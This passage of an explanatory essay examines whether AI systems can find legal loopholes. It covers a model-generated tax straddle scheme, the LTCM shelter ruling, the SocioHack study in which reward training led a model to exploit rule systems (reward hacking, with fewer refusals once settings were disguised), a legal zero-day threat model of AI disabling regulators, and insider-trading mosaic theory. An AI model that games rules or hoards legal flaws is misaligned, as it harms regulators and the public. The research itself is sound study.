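2. The other members pay in $60 million, which cuts the taxpayer's share of the fund to 20 per cent.
3. In a later accounting period of the same tax year, the fund closes the winning half. Only $2 million of the gain goes to the taxpayer.

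The taxpayer reports a net loss of $6 million, although the fund has broken even and the taxpayer's stake is still worth $16 million. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, a taxpayer with enough other gains would save $1.2 million that year. Section 1092 of the tax code restricts losses on straddles, but the taxpayer avoids the restriction by closing both halves in the same tax year.

The prompt supplied the legal authorities, background facts and goals of a known strategy that also used common trust funds and straddles, so the model did not have to discover that the two might work together. The model contributed the sequence of steps, including the other members' payment between the two sales.

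The scheme in the IRS notice runs in a different order. The fund sells the winning half first, while its only members are investors who don't care about the tax. The taxpayer buys an 80 per cent share the next month, just before the fund sells the losing half. Both schemes change the members' shares between the two sales, so a sceptic could call the model's version a variation on the one in the notice. Its creators disagree, and an extract in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) calls it "fundamentally different" in several ways. The extract also says that the model's scheme would probably lose in court and that taxpayers would likely have to report it to the IRS.

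The model did not identify a bank willing to run the fund or any other members to join it. In the example, the other members report a combined net gain of $6 million and have to raise $60 million at the right moment. They would agree to join only if they owed little or no US tax on the gain, or if somebody paid them enough. Nobody could identify such people by reading the tax code.

### Searching a formal model of the law

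A computer can also search for tax strategies without reading legal text, if people first translate the law into exact rules. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, did this for selected company and tax laws in the United States, Ireland, Bermuda, the Netherlands and the European Union. Their program started with an American company that owned a patent. The company could set up subsidiaries, license the patent from one company to another and transfer its ownership. The program tried thousands of combinations of these steps and calculated the profit after tax.

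The researchers compared plans that earned the same revenue in the same four countries. If the law treated such plans equally, their profits after tax should have been similar, but some were far more profitable. The most profitable plans relied unusually often on Dutch rules about low-tax places such as Bermuda. A second program then searched these plans for a shared structure and found the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which multinational companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

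In the model's example, a German subsidiary earns $300 million and can pay 90 per cent of it, or $270 million, to a Dutch company for the use of the patent. The Dutch company pays 90 per cent of that, or $243 million, to an Irish company managed from Bermuda. Irish law followed the British tradition of looking at where a company was managed, so it did not treat this one as Irish. Therefore, 81 per cent of the German revenue goes to a company that pays very little tax.

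The program needed no facts about any real company because the researchers assumed the revenues. But they also chose which laws to include and already knew which scheme they hoped to find. The result is therefore a rediscovery, and o1-preview's strategy is stronger evidence that a machine can find something new. The program is more reliable, though, because it can't invent a convenient fact as the language models did.

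The main obstacle is translating the law into formal rules. Fratrič and colleagues tried using language models for this, but even the larger ones were not good enough. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) also favours formal rules, after GPT-4o noticed an inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three prompting methods. The models in both studies are old, and better translation would let a program based on formal rules cover far more law.

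### A tax shelter at Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management tried a strategy much like the first one in Shelter Check before trading losses destroyed the fund in 1998. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's August 2004 ruling in *Long Term Capital Holdings v. United States of America* describes how the fund carried out the strategy.

The loss began with Onslow Trading and Commercial, a company registered in the Turks and Caicos Islands and run from Britain. It leased computers and trucks, rented them out again and collected most of the rent in advance. It paid no US tax on this money because it was foreign, and no British tax because the rent was not yet due. It handed the cash and the leases to American companies in return for preferred shares. Because the duty to pay the original rent went with the leases, the shares were worth only about 1 per cent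 of the cash. Onslow still claimed a basis in the shares equal to the full value of what it had given up.

A US tax loss was useful to the fund's partners but not to Onslow. In 1996 Onslow put the shares into one of the fund's partnerships in return for a stake, and a year later it sold the stake to the partners' management company. Under partnership tax law, the loss built into the shares would go to the partners. In December 1997 the fund sold some of the shares for $1,078,400, claimed a basis of $107,136,628 and reported a loss of just over $106 million.

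The fund had the cooperation of people and institutions, which nobody can get just by reading a statute. The investment bank Babcock & Brown had designed the lease deals and was looking for a buyer for the losses. Equipment owners and banks had agreed to take part in the leases. The partners had enough taxable income to use the losses, and they lent Onslow $9.3 million towards its $10.3 million stake.

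The fund also paid two law firms about $1 million for legal opinions and related work. It insisted on opinions that the tax treatment "should" succeed, a term lawyers use to express a high level of confidence. Its partners discussed how the opinions would protect them from penalties.

### Why the shelter failed

Judge Janet Bond Arterton rejected the loss under the economic substance doctrine, which lets courts disregard a transaction that has no real purpose or effect apart from saving tax. She did not decide whether the leases had given the shares such a high basis.

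She first asked whether a prudent investor could have expected a profit before tax. The fund could expect about $1.96 million from Onslow: $1.05 million in management fees, $0.79 million in interest on its loans and $0.12 million for options that let Onslow sell its stake back. She counted about $3.5 million in expenses, which included legal costs, $1.2 million to Babcock & Brown under a consulting contract that required no work, and $1.25 million to the lawyer who had proposed the deal. The fund could therefore expect to lose about $1.5 million before tax. She also counted a payment of several million dollars to Myron Scholes, the partner in charge, which was larger than the expected return.

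She then looked for a business purpose and found none. The partners said they wanted fees and a relationship with Babcock & Brown. But less than two weeks after the second part of the deal, Scholes wrote a memo to colleagues about how best to use $385 million in expected tax losses. His fellow Nobel laureate Robert Merton had thought "OTC", the initials everyone used for Onslow, was the name of the trade rather than a company.

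Arterton also rejected the loss under the step transaction doctrine, which lets a court treat a series of prearranged steps as one. She concluded that Onslow had in effect sold the shares to the fund, so the fund's basis was the roughly $1 million it had paid for them.

Scholes understood these doctrines well and had written a book on tax strategy that covered both. His plan still failed, because the outcome depended on operational facts such as the fees, the loans and his own memo. A language model could also know the doctrines and design a strategy around an investment with a real profit before tax. But the taxpayer would then have to find such an investment, which was difficult even for this fund, despite its knowledge of theory.

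The legal opinions did not protect the fund from penalties. One firm delivered its written opinion nine months after the fund filed its tax return, and based it partly on assumptions that the fund told it to make, including that the deal had a business purpose. The fund had also combined the loss with other figures under the label "Net Unrealized Gains", which the judge considered an attempt to hide the loss from the IRS. O'Connor (2004), in *Statement of Eileen J. O'Connor*, welcomed the ruling for the Justice Department and said it confirmed that "unreasonable legal opinions" would not protect investors. The fund's side appealed the penalty in a brief by Horowitz, Moore and colleagues (2005), *Long Term Capital Holdings Appeals Penalty*, and lost.

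### The doctrine since then

Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) explains that, where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

The law does not say clearly when the economic substance doctrine is relevant, and a recent case depended on that question. In 2018 the telecommunications group Liberty Global used a gap between the starting dates of two rules in the 2017 tax law, according to Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms district court economic substance doctrine*. The company admitted that the first three steps of its plan failed both tests, but argued that the doctrine did not apply. In April 2026 an appeals court ruled against it,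 and it lost its claim to a $110 million refund, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026).

Eid dissented and later wrote that the majority's approach left so much to courts and the government that taxpayers would lack clarity. She favored looking at how courts had used the doctrine in earlier cases, and pointed out that in 2025 the US Tax Court had also required a separate decision on relevance. Even if a model interpreted every statute and ruling perfectly, its tax strategy would still depend on a guess about how judges will settle such a disagreement.

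A tax strategy that would lose in court can still save money if nobody challenges it. Suppose a taxpayer saves an amount S, and q is the probability that the IRS finds the scheme and wins. A taxpayer who loses repays S and may owe a penalty of 40 per cent of S, the higher of the two rates in the Long-Term case. With that penalty, and ignoring fees and interest, the expected gain is (1 − q)S − 0.4qS, which is positive whenever q is below about 71 per cent.

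The difference between "viable" and "correct" therefore matters in practice. A taxpayer willing to take a risk needs a respectable argument and a low chance of an audit, but doesn't need to be right about the law. If models make such arguments easy to produce, the IRS could face many more weak strategies with no more staff to examine them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues hope that the IRS will use models to find and close loopholes first. The IRS has one advantage, because it can rewrite a regulation without having to find a bank, a foreign partner or a taxpayer with the right gains.

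## Loopholes in regulations and statutes found by language models

Tax shelters are one kind of loophole, meaning conduct that satisfies the text of a rule but defeats its purpose. Air travellers use a simpler one, called hidden-city ticketing. Suppose a flight from Boston to Chicago costs $320, but a ticket from Boston to Denver with a change of planes in Chicago costs $210, because more airlines compete for passengers to Denver. Someone going to Chicago can buy the Denver ticket, leave the airport in Chicago and save $110. They can bring only hand luggage, because a checked bag would go on to Denver.

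The general theory behind hidden-city ticketing is that airlines set fares by competition more than by distance. The published rule is the airline's contract of carriage. If the contract forbids passengers to skip a flight, as many now do, hidden-city ticketing violates the rule's text as well as its purpose and is no longer a loophole. The operational facts are the day's fares to the layover city and to the ticketed destination, which anyone can look up.

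Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a transaction so that a lighter rule applies, without changing its economic substance. If strict safety certification starts at thirty seats, for example, a regional airline can avoid it by carrying the same passengers in nineteen-seat planes.

### Training a model on 72 rule systems

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score is a poor measure of what the developers want, the model may learn to raise the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same kind of training would lead a model to find loopholes in regulations.

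The SocioHack benchmark consists of 72 simulated rule systems. The 32 historical systems are based on real rules that people exploited and rule-makers later amended, such as those on share trading by company insiders and the NBA's salary cap. The researchers removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key. GPT-5.1 wrote 20 synthetic systems with planted loopholes, which people then checked. It also rewrote those 20 to produce another 20 set in fictional worlds.

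Training on each system worked as follows.

1. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules, the scoring system and a list of prohibited strategies. In the airline system, it earns a point for every dollar saved and fifty points for arriving.
2. It writes six plans in ordinary prose.
3. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, acts as a simulator. It matches each plan to actions from a fixed list, works out the consequences and calculates a score. The first model never sees the list of actions or the rules for their consequences.
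4. A plan that breaks a prohibition earns no reward. Any other plan earns 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, plus up to 1 for its rank within the group.
5. Training adjusts the model to make plans with above-average rewards more likely.
6. Each successful exploit becomes a new prohibition, and the next round begins.

Ten rounds produced 60 plans per system. An AI judge compared the exploits with the amendments in the answer key. On average, the exploits used the weakness behind 61.25 per cent of a historical system's amendments (recall). Of all the exploits, 90.85 per cent matched an amendment (precision). The instructions were to achieve a high score and did not mention loopholes, although the growing list of prohibitions gave some indication of what sort of plan scored well.

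Multiplying the points lost for bad outcomes by 20 delayed the model's first exploit, but the model still found most of the historical loopholes. In runs of 100 rounds on credit cards and drug patents, the model's later plans complied with the wording of new prohibitions but kept the same underlying exploit.

### How much the model already knew

Liu and colleagues compared reward training with three methods that used the same number of plans but left the model unchanged. The table gives the recall of each.

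| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 separate attempts without feedback | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated attempts with a growing list of prohibitions | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reward training | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The untrained model recovered 53.75 per cent of the historical amendments in 60 attempts, and training added only 7.5 percentage points, so most of the knowledge must have been in the model already.

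The model may simply have remembered famous loopholes. The researchers took the historical ones from news reports, forums and policy documents, and the model had probably read many similar pages. Its airline plan recommends "hidden city" tickets by name and suggests browsing in incognito mode, a familiar tip from travel websites.

The drug patent results give a similar impression. The model first stacked several 30-month delays on a generic competitor, a tactic Congress stopped in 2003. Its next exploits included paying competitors to delay their products, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. It then used tactics that Congress has debated but not banned. Liu and colleagues point out that this sequence follows the order of the real reforms. A model that had read about the reforms could easily produce the same order.

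GPT-5.1 made up the planted loopholes for the benchmark, so memory of particular cases can't explain the results on them. Reward training still recovered about 52 per cent of them. At its best stage of training, a model trained only on the historical systems beat models trained directly on the synthetic and fictional systems by more than 15 percentage points. Practice on real regulations evidently taught it something that also worked on invented ones.

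The planted loopholes follow ten patterns from academic literature, such as schools raising their graduation rates by discharging weak students. The model may therefore have remembered the pattern rather than the specific case. But such a pattern is general theory, so this explanation supports the view that a system can find loopholes with theory and the published rules.

### Removing the real names and settings

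Of the systems in SocioHack, the fictional ones come closest to testing whether removing names removes the hazard. GPT-5.1 made them by moving each synthetic system to a setting such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance. It replaced even general institutional words such as "council", but kept the scoring, the constraints and the effects of each action.

Recall on the fictional systems ranged from 51 to 61 per cent, and every method did at least as well on them as on the synthetic originals. Separate attempts without feedback did 16 points better on the fictional systems. With only 20 systems in each set, that gain could partly be chance, but there is no sign that the model needed to recognise a real institution to find a loophole in its rules.

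When the researchers told the model outright to hack a system and find a loophole, it refused much less often for the new, fictional systems than for the synthetic ones, although the loopholes were the same. When they asked for a high score instead, it almost never refused in either setting.

This is good evidence about names in a prompt but weaker evidence about names in training data, because the model had already been trained on text full of real schools, companies and regulators when it was given the magical academy. The synthetic systems also contained no references to real events before they were rewritten, so the rewriting mainly disguised the type of institution. Liu and colleagues did not rewrite the historical systems, where a large drop in recall would have suggested that the model depended on recognising those cases.

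Finding a loophole also isn't enough to profit from it. The airline plan advises travellers to look for cheap tickets with connections but doesn't name a route, date or fare, though a fare search would provide these in minutes. The drug patent plan would need a valuable patent and a competitor willing to accept payment, and an online search can't secure the competitor's consent.

### The simulator and the judge

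Gemini 3 Flash interpreted the plans, scored them, wrote the new prohibitions and judged the final matches, so its mistakes could affect every stage. To check its judgement, two people labelled 100 pairs of exploits and amendments. They agreed on 83, and a third person settled the rest. Gemini's labels matched the final ones on 93. It wrongly gave credit for removing pre-ticked consent boxes, which the amendment required, and it missed a plan to avoid certification by using nineteen-seat planes.

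Broad plans may have received too much credit. Liu and colleagues report that the airline plan matches nine of the ten amendments in its system. One match is based on the plan's advice to include fuel surcharges when comparing total costs, which any careful traveller does and which is hardly a loophole. A plan that lists many things to consider can match many amendments without explaining how to exploit any of them.

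The model might also have learned the simulator's quirks instead of weaknesses in the rules. To test this, the researchers showed the model pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would score higher. It was right only 53.7 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. This is evidence that it hadn't learned the quirks, but it isn't conclusive, since training can teach a model to exploit a quirk that it can't identify when asked.

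A loophole that a language model finds outside a simulator may depend on a law that doesn't exist. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites evidence that the rate of invented legal citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, now about a year old, invented more citations than the best mid-2024 version of GPT-4o.

A long list of possible flaws may be of little use, even when the text is real. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), Llama 3.3 flagged 312 ambiguities in 20 Greek laws, or about 16 per law. Repeated runs on five of the laws gave similar proportions of each type of ambiguity, but that consistency doesn't show how many of the ambiguities anyone could exploit.

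### Flaws planted in real statutes

Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, gave models a narrower task that left less room for broad answers. In software, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the developer knows about it. Sadler and Sherburn define a legal zero-day as a new discovery about how the law works that comes from outside the legal system, takes effect without a court case, causes serious disruption, and takes weeks or months to fix. They worry that an AI system could collect such flaws and use them to disable a regulator at a critical moment.

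Testing models on undiscovered flaws in real law would be dangerous, so volunteer lawyers planted flaws in existing statutes. They looked for clauses that the rest of a statute depended on and made small, plausible changes to them. In one puzzle, a lawyer narrowed some definitions so that they still matched the ordinary meaning of the words but left a range of harmful conduct legal. A reader had to trace each definition to the duties that relied on it to find the flaw. Each puzzle took an expert three to ten hours to write.

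The models received the original and altered texts and had to identify the flaw and explain its consequences. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 10.00 per cent ± 13.50, followed by OpenAI's o3 at 6.67 per cent ± 9.70. The other four models scored between 1.85 and 5.19 per cent. The margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals, so the highest result is compatible with any score from zero to 23.5 per cent, and the ranking is weak evidence of which models are better at the task.

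These scores are much lower than SocioHack's, but the two tests measure different things. A SocioHack plan could match any of several known amendments, and the model had 60 chances, whereas Legal Zero-Days accepted only one answer to each puzzle. The planted changes were also new, so remembering a famous loophole didn't help. But the lawyers had shortened the statutes to the sections needed to find the flaw, which made the task easier than searching the law as a whole.

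All six models date from 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them. Sadler and Sherburn have not updated their paper since August 2025, and nobody else appears to have published a newer run. Current models are much better at long chains of reasoning and would almost certainly score higher, but it is hard to say by how much.

### The Australian citizenship crisis

Sadler and Sherburn's main real-world example is the crisis that began in Australia's Parliament in July 2017. Section 44(i) of the constitution, in force since 1901, disqualifies citizens of a foreign power from Parliament. In *Sykes v Cleary* (1992), the High Court held that this covers dual citizens unless they have taken reasonable steps to give up the foreign citizenship. Honest History (2017) notes that a Parliamentary Library paper described the section and the disputes about it in 2004. Yet Muller (2017) reports that only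 five members had lost their seats over constitutional eligibility before the Parliament elected in 2016.

The crisis started when John Cameron, a barrister in Perth, asked New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs to search a register for two senators with New Zealand backgrounds, Scott Ludlam and Derryn Hinch. He expected to find that Ludlam had given up his New Zealand citizenship and Hinch had not, but Hinch (2017), in *Hinch's Senate diary*, quotes him as saying "it was the other way around". Ludlam resigned on 14 July after nine years in the Senate. Cameron knew from the constitution what to look for, but he needed the register to find out which senator was still a New Zealand citizen.

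Another senator, Larissa Waters, resigned within days, and journalists began asking about other members. In late July they contacted the office of Barnaby Joyce, the deputy prime minister. Joyce was born in Australia and said he had not known he was a New Zealander, but his citizenship followed from a few dates. In *Submissions of the Hon. Barnaby Joyce MP*, Joyce (2017) accepted that he had been a New Zealander all his life.

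- His father, James, was born in New Zealand in 1924 and moved to Australia in 1947.
- New Zealand created its own citizenship on 1 January 1949, and the law made James a citizen although he had left.
- The same law gave citizenship to any child born later whose father was a citizen at the time.
- Barnaby was born in 1967. James gave up his New Zealand citizenship in 1978, but this did not change his son's.

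Anyone who knew these facts about Joyce's father and had read New Zealand's citizenship law could therefore have worked out, without seeing a register, that Joyce was a New Zealand citizen. Joyce knew where his father was born, but from about the age of ten he had believed that his father was only an Australian citizen. He paid $390.60 to give up his own New Zealand citizenship in August 2017.

Other cases were harder to work out. Senator Matthew Canavan's mother told him on 18 July that she had put his name on a form years earlier, when she registered as an Italian citizen living abroad. According to the High Court of Australia's summary of his case, whether he was an Italian citizen also depended on how a 1983 decision by Italy's Constitutional Court affected a 1912 law. An outsider would have needed to know Italian law and see the family's paperwork, and might still have reached the wrong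 answer. The High Court's *In the Matters of Questions Referred to the Court of Disputed Returns* (2017) reports that the judges did not find him to be an Italian citizen.

The same ruling, on 27 October 2017, disqualified Joyce, Ludlam, Waters and two other senators. The government's lawyers had argued that people who did not know about their foreign citizenship should keep their seats. The judges unanimously rejected this, partly because a test based on knowledge would create uncertainty. They followed the majority view in the 1992 case.

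Fifteen members of that Parliament lost their seats or resigned under section 44(i), according to Church (2022). Four of them resigned on 9 May 2018, after the High Court ruled that candidates must normally have completed the process of giving up a foreign citizenship before nomination, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Five leave the Parliament*. The High Court declared Joyce's seat vacant, and he won it back at a by-election, according to Twomey (2017) in *Section 44 of the Constitution*. Sadler and Sherburn wrongly say the crisis forced him to resign. They also say it paralysed normal government for about 18 months. The resignations of May 2018 came ten months after Ludlam's.

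The crisis also fits the definition of a legal zero-day less well than Sadler and Sherburn suggest. Cameron discovered a fact about Ludlam, and the rule it triggered had been public for 116 years. Sadler and Sherburn could reply that the law was not fully settled, since the government expected a different ruling on members who did not know they were dual citizens. But Ludlam and Waters resigned without waiting for that ruling, and Joyce's case did need a court ruling.

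Some people may have known the facts earlier. Cameron later alleged that the two main parties had an "unspoken agreement" not to expose each other's members, according to The New Daily's *‘Unspoken agreement’* (2017).

An AI system that knew constitutional and citizenship law could have used published biographies to list members to investigate, but the list would have included some innocent people. In 2019, a newspaper reported that the prime minister, Scott Morrison, had not ruled out one way he could in theory have become a New Zealander, and Bonham (2019) pointed out that this did not mean he was one. To remove a particular member, the system would have needed a register entry or enough family history to replace it.

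Australia has not changed the rule. A parliamentary committee recommended a referendum on it in May 2018. The Australian Government (2024) replied six years later that too much time had passed for a substantive response. However, more of the facts are now public. Before the 2022 election, the electoral commission published candidates' eligibility checklists, and the press used them to identify more candidates who might be disqualified.

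## The mosaic theory in securities law

Under what lawyers call the mosaic theory, US law lets investors trade on a fact that a company has not announced if they inferred it from pieces of information that were each public or too minor to matter alone. The inferred fact can be one that other investors would pay to know. If a company's director tells an investor the same fact, trading on it may be a crime.

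### What makes a trade illegal

US law treats insider trading as a kind of fraud and does not require buyers and sellers of shares to know the same things. Shareholders are entitled to trust their company's directors, so a director who buys shares while hiding good news deceives them, whereas a stranger who has guessed the news does not.

The hidden information must be material and non-public. It is material if a reasonable shareholder would very probably consider it important because it significantly changes the "total mix" of available information. Courts judge whether an uncertain event is material by its probability and its size, so even a fairly small chance of a takeover can be material. Information is non-public until investors in general can get it.

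Two phone calls in July 1972 show the difference between information a company may give an analyst and an illegal tip. Liggett & Myers sold cigarettes, J&B Scotch and Alpo dog food. Its earnings had dropped sharply that spring, but the public didn't know. On 10 July, the analyst Peter Barry suggested to a company spokesman that customers had stocked up on Scotch earlier and that a rival dog food was hurting Alpo. The spokesman confirmed both points. He was noncommittal about whether earnings might fall by 10 per cent, but said a preliminary earnings statement would come out in a week or so. Barry had never known Liggett to issue one, so he inferred that earnings would be disappointing.

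On 17 July another analyst, Robert Cummins, asked the chief financial officer whether there was a good possibility that earnings would be down. The officer grudgingly said yes and added that this was confidential. The next day, Liggett announced earnings of about $1.46 a share for the half-year, down from $1.82.

People who had bought shares that month sued the company. In *Elkind v. Liggett & Myers, Inc.* (1980), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the first call had revealed nothing material. It sent the claim over the second call back to the lower court to work out damages. Davidowitz's 2014 law journal note, *Abandoning the ‘Mosaic Theory’*, quotes the court's explanation that a skilled analyst may "piece seemingly inconsequential data together with public information into a mosaic". Barry had done this, whereas Cummins had asked for the answer directly.

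### Who gave the information, and why

Investors may sometimes trade even on a material secret that someone has told them outright. In 1973 a former officer of the insurer Equity Funding told the analyst Raymond Dirks that fraud had vastly inflated the company's assets. Dirks investigated and told his clients, and five investment advisers sold holdings worth more than $16 million. The SEC, the US securities regulator, censured him for passing on the information.

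In *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Dirks. The majority accepted that his discovery had needed no analysis, but held that merely possessing non-public information does not create a duty to refrain from trading. Someone who receives a tip takes on that duty only if the insider broke a duty by giving it and the recipient knew or should have known this. For the tip to be a breach, the insider must have benefited personally, for example by being paid or by making a gift to a friend. The justices worried that a stricter rule would inhibit analysts, who routinely question executives to "ferret out and analyze information".

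This left room for executives to give favoured analysts early warning of bad results. The SEC restricted the practice with Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"). Under the SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), a company that intentionally gives material non-public information to investment professionals must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company must publish the information promptly, usually within 24 hours.

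Regulation FD leaves the mosaic theory intact. A company may give an analyst an immaterial piece of information even if, unknown to the company, it completes a material picture. A piece is material if a reasonable investor would see its significance, so an analyst's unusual insight does not make it material. But a company cannot evade the rule by breaking a material fact into pieces that seem immaterial. An executive who privately tells an analyst that earnings will match the forecasts has probably broken the rule.

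### Estimating a retailer's sales

Suppose a retailer is about to publish its quarterly sales, and most analysts expect $10.2 billion. One analyst makes a separate estimate.

1. The published accounts show sales of $10 billion in the same quarter last year, with $8 billion from stores and $2 billion online.
2. Satellite images show that shoppers filled 27 per cent of the parking spaces this quarter, compared with 30 per cent a year earlier. That is a 10 per cent fall. In the past, each 1 per cent fall in cars has gone with a 0.4 per cent fall in store sales, so the images suggest a 4 per cent fall in store sales.
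3. Card data from a sample of shoppers show spending down 3 per cent in stores and up 5 per cent online.
4. Averaging the two store estimates gives a fall of 3.5 per cent, to $7.72 billion. Online sales come to $2.1 billion, for a total of $9.82 billion.

The estimate is $380 million below what other analysts expect. If the store figure is wrong by three percentage points, the total changes by $240 million. Even the higher figure, $10.06 billion, would be a disappointment, so the analyst bets that the share price will fall.

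| Input | Kind of knowledge | May the analyst trade on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cars usually mean lower sales, and disappointing sales usually lower the share price | General theory | Yes |
| Last year's sales | Findable in the accounts | Yes |
| Car counts and card data | Findable at a price | Yes, if the seller had the right to sell them |
| This quarter's sales, estimated at $9.82 billion | Derived from the inputs above | Yes |
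| The finance director's private statement that sales will be about $9.8 billion | An operational fact from inside the company | No, if the director broke a duty for personal benefit and the analyst knew |

The director's statement is material even though it gives almost the same number as the estimate, because it removes the doubt that would have kept the analyst's position small. Even if the director received no personal benefit, the company would probably have broken Regulation FD.

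The director could safely mention that repairs had closed the car parks at 20 of the company's 1,800 stores. Most investors would ignore this, but the analyst could use it to correct the car count. Davidowitz cites a harder case from the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin. The sales of a single Gap store are not material, but an analyst who collects figures from enough store managers may end up with something close to material information. The SEC declined to set a fixed threshold for materiality, so there is no set number of stores at which the combined figures become material.

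### What the inference earns

Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over car parks and count the cars. Since 2011, investors have been able to buy such counts from satellite companies. *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2024) tested the value of these counts with images of stores belonging to 44 US retailers between 2011 and 2017. In the third quarter of 2016, for example, cars filled 26.37 per cent of the spaces at 1,210 Target stores, down from 26.94 per cent a year earlier.

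Growth in car numbers predicted growth in sales only loosely, with a correlation of 0.38. This implies that sales growth was about 0.45 percentage points lower for each 1 per cent fall in the share of spaces filled. The satellites photographed each location at about the same time of day, missed underground car parks and covered only 58 per cent of the retailers' stores.

The researchers then tested a strategy of buying shares in the 25 per cent of retailers with the strongest growth in car numbers and betting against the 25 per cent with the weakest. Over the three days around each earnings announcement, the first group beat the market by 1.66 per cent and the second fell short by 3.10 per cent, after adjusting for company size and valuation. The two bets together earned 4.76 per cent, or 4.73 per cent after the cost of borrowing shares.

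A fund that put $10 million into each side every quarter would have made about $1.9 million a year before other trading costs. The data cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, plus processing. Someone with $10,000 on each side would have made about $1,900 a year, so the data were not worth buying for most private investors. On balance, private investors bought shares in the retailers that were about to report bad news. The returns come from past data and may have shrunk since, because share prices gradually came to reflect the information earlier as more investors used it.

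Such inference also makes secret figures less valuable. Katona and colleagues cite a study by Mukherjee, Panayotov and Shon, who found that oil prices react more to official inventory figures in cloudy weeks, when satellites get a poorer view of the storage tanks. In clear weeks, traders have presumably already estimated the inventories more accurately. Shu's *Dividend Policy in the Era of Big Data* summarizes Zhu's (2019) finding that car-park data reduced the profits from insider trading.

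### The Galleon case

Raj Rajaratnam, founder of the hedge fund firm Galleon, claimed to have traded on a mosaic of information. Prosecutors accused him of making about $63 million from inside tips, while his lawyers said he had used public information, according to Rediff's *Rajaratnam found guilty, faces jail for up to 25 years* (2011). A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in May 2011. Financial Advisor's *Rajaratnam Gets 11-Year Prison Term for Insider Trading* reported his sentence.

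One of the tips concerned a $5 billion investment in Goldman Sachs by Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, which the bank's board discussed by telephone on 23 September 2008. Courthouse News quotes the indictment's claim that the assistant of Rajat Gupta, a Goldman director, called Rajaratnam about 16 seconds after Gupta left the meeting. Galleon ordered 350,000 Goldman shares two minutes before the market closed. The SEC's *Rajat Gupta and Raj Rajaratnam* says that Galleon bought more than 215,000. Goldman's accounts might have suggested that the bank needed money, but they could not have shown what its board had just discussed.

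Other trades did involve plenty of public information. In 2008 many investors knew that the internet company Akamai was under pressure from competitors, and some analysts recommended selling its shares. But few expected it to lower its earnings forecast. A trader named Danielle Chiesi told Rajaratnam that she had "just heard" it would, and he then tripled his bet against the company. In *United States v. Rajaratnam* (2011), Judge Richard Holwell of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York explained that the government had to prove only that Rajaratnam had used what Chiesi told him, even if he had also relied on public information.

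In 2013 an appeals court approved an instruction that jurors could convict if inside information was "a factor, however small" in a decision to trade, according to Hedge Fund Law Report. A trader who built a mosaic from legitimate research can therefore still be convicted if the trade also relied on an illegal tip. Under that instruction, the verdict alone does not prove that the tips were decisive.

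Galleon's Raj Rajaratnam sold all his Google shares and bet against the company immediately after speaking to a contact who had been in touch with an employee of Google's investor relations firm. Others at Galleon were taking the opposite position at the time. They had similar training and shared much of their information at morning meetings, so the contact's tip probably explains why he traded differently.

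Rajaratnam also had mosaics assembled as cover for inside information. A colleague testified that Rajaratnam had asked for emails giving reasons to buy shares in the chipmaker ATI other than the takeover they had secretly heard about. The public reasons in such emails might be sound, so it is hard to tell from a written analysis whether it led to the trade or only hid the tip behind it.

Lawyers disagreed about what the verdict meant for honest analysts. Smythe (2011), in *Raj Verdict Deals A Blow To Mosaic Defense*, reported that some saw it as a setback. Sidley's *The Raj Rajaratnam Conviction* (2011) argued that the verdict stemmed from unusual facts and did not rule out sound mosaic defences. Davidowitz went further, arguing that the mosaic theory itself amounts to illegal insider trading, partly because the defence had failed for Rajaratnam and two others. Sidley's view seems more convincing,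 since a jury can convict someone who received direct tips without rejecting inference from immaterial information. Regulation FD also expressly leaves room for such inference.

### Restricting facts at their source

Securities law restricts particular facts, mainly by regulating the people who hold them first. In *Dirks*, the justices quoted an SEC commissioner who wanted to police insiders rather than "information per se and its possession". The law does not limit how much an analyst may know about retailing or how well they may reason. Secrecy law, by contrast, can restrict a compilation of individually harmless pieces of information.

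Trading on an inference is legally riskier for people inside a company. SEC Actions' *The Verdict in the Rajaratnam Insider Trading Case* describes cases in which the SEC charged employees who had guessed that a takeover was coming from what they saw at work, such as executives touring a plant. An outsider who saw the same visitors from the street would have had a much stronger defence.

AI could change which facts count as material, because the test depends on what a reasonable investor would notice. If ordinary investors use systems that recognise the importance of 20 closed car parks, a company might no longer be free to mention the closures to one analyst. Executives who had the same systems would also find it harder to claim they did not know what a piece of information would reveal. However, analytical skill has not always made up for missing data. Katona and colleagues cite a 2021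 study in which satellite data helped human analysts forecast earnings more accurately than an AI algorithm, though that algorithm was far less capable than current models.

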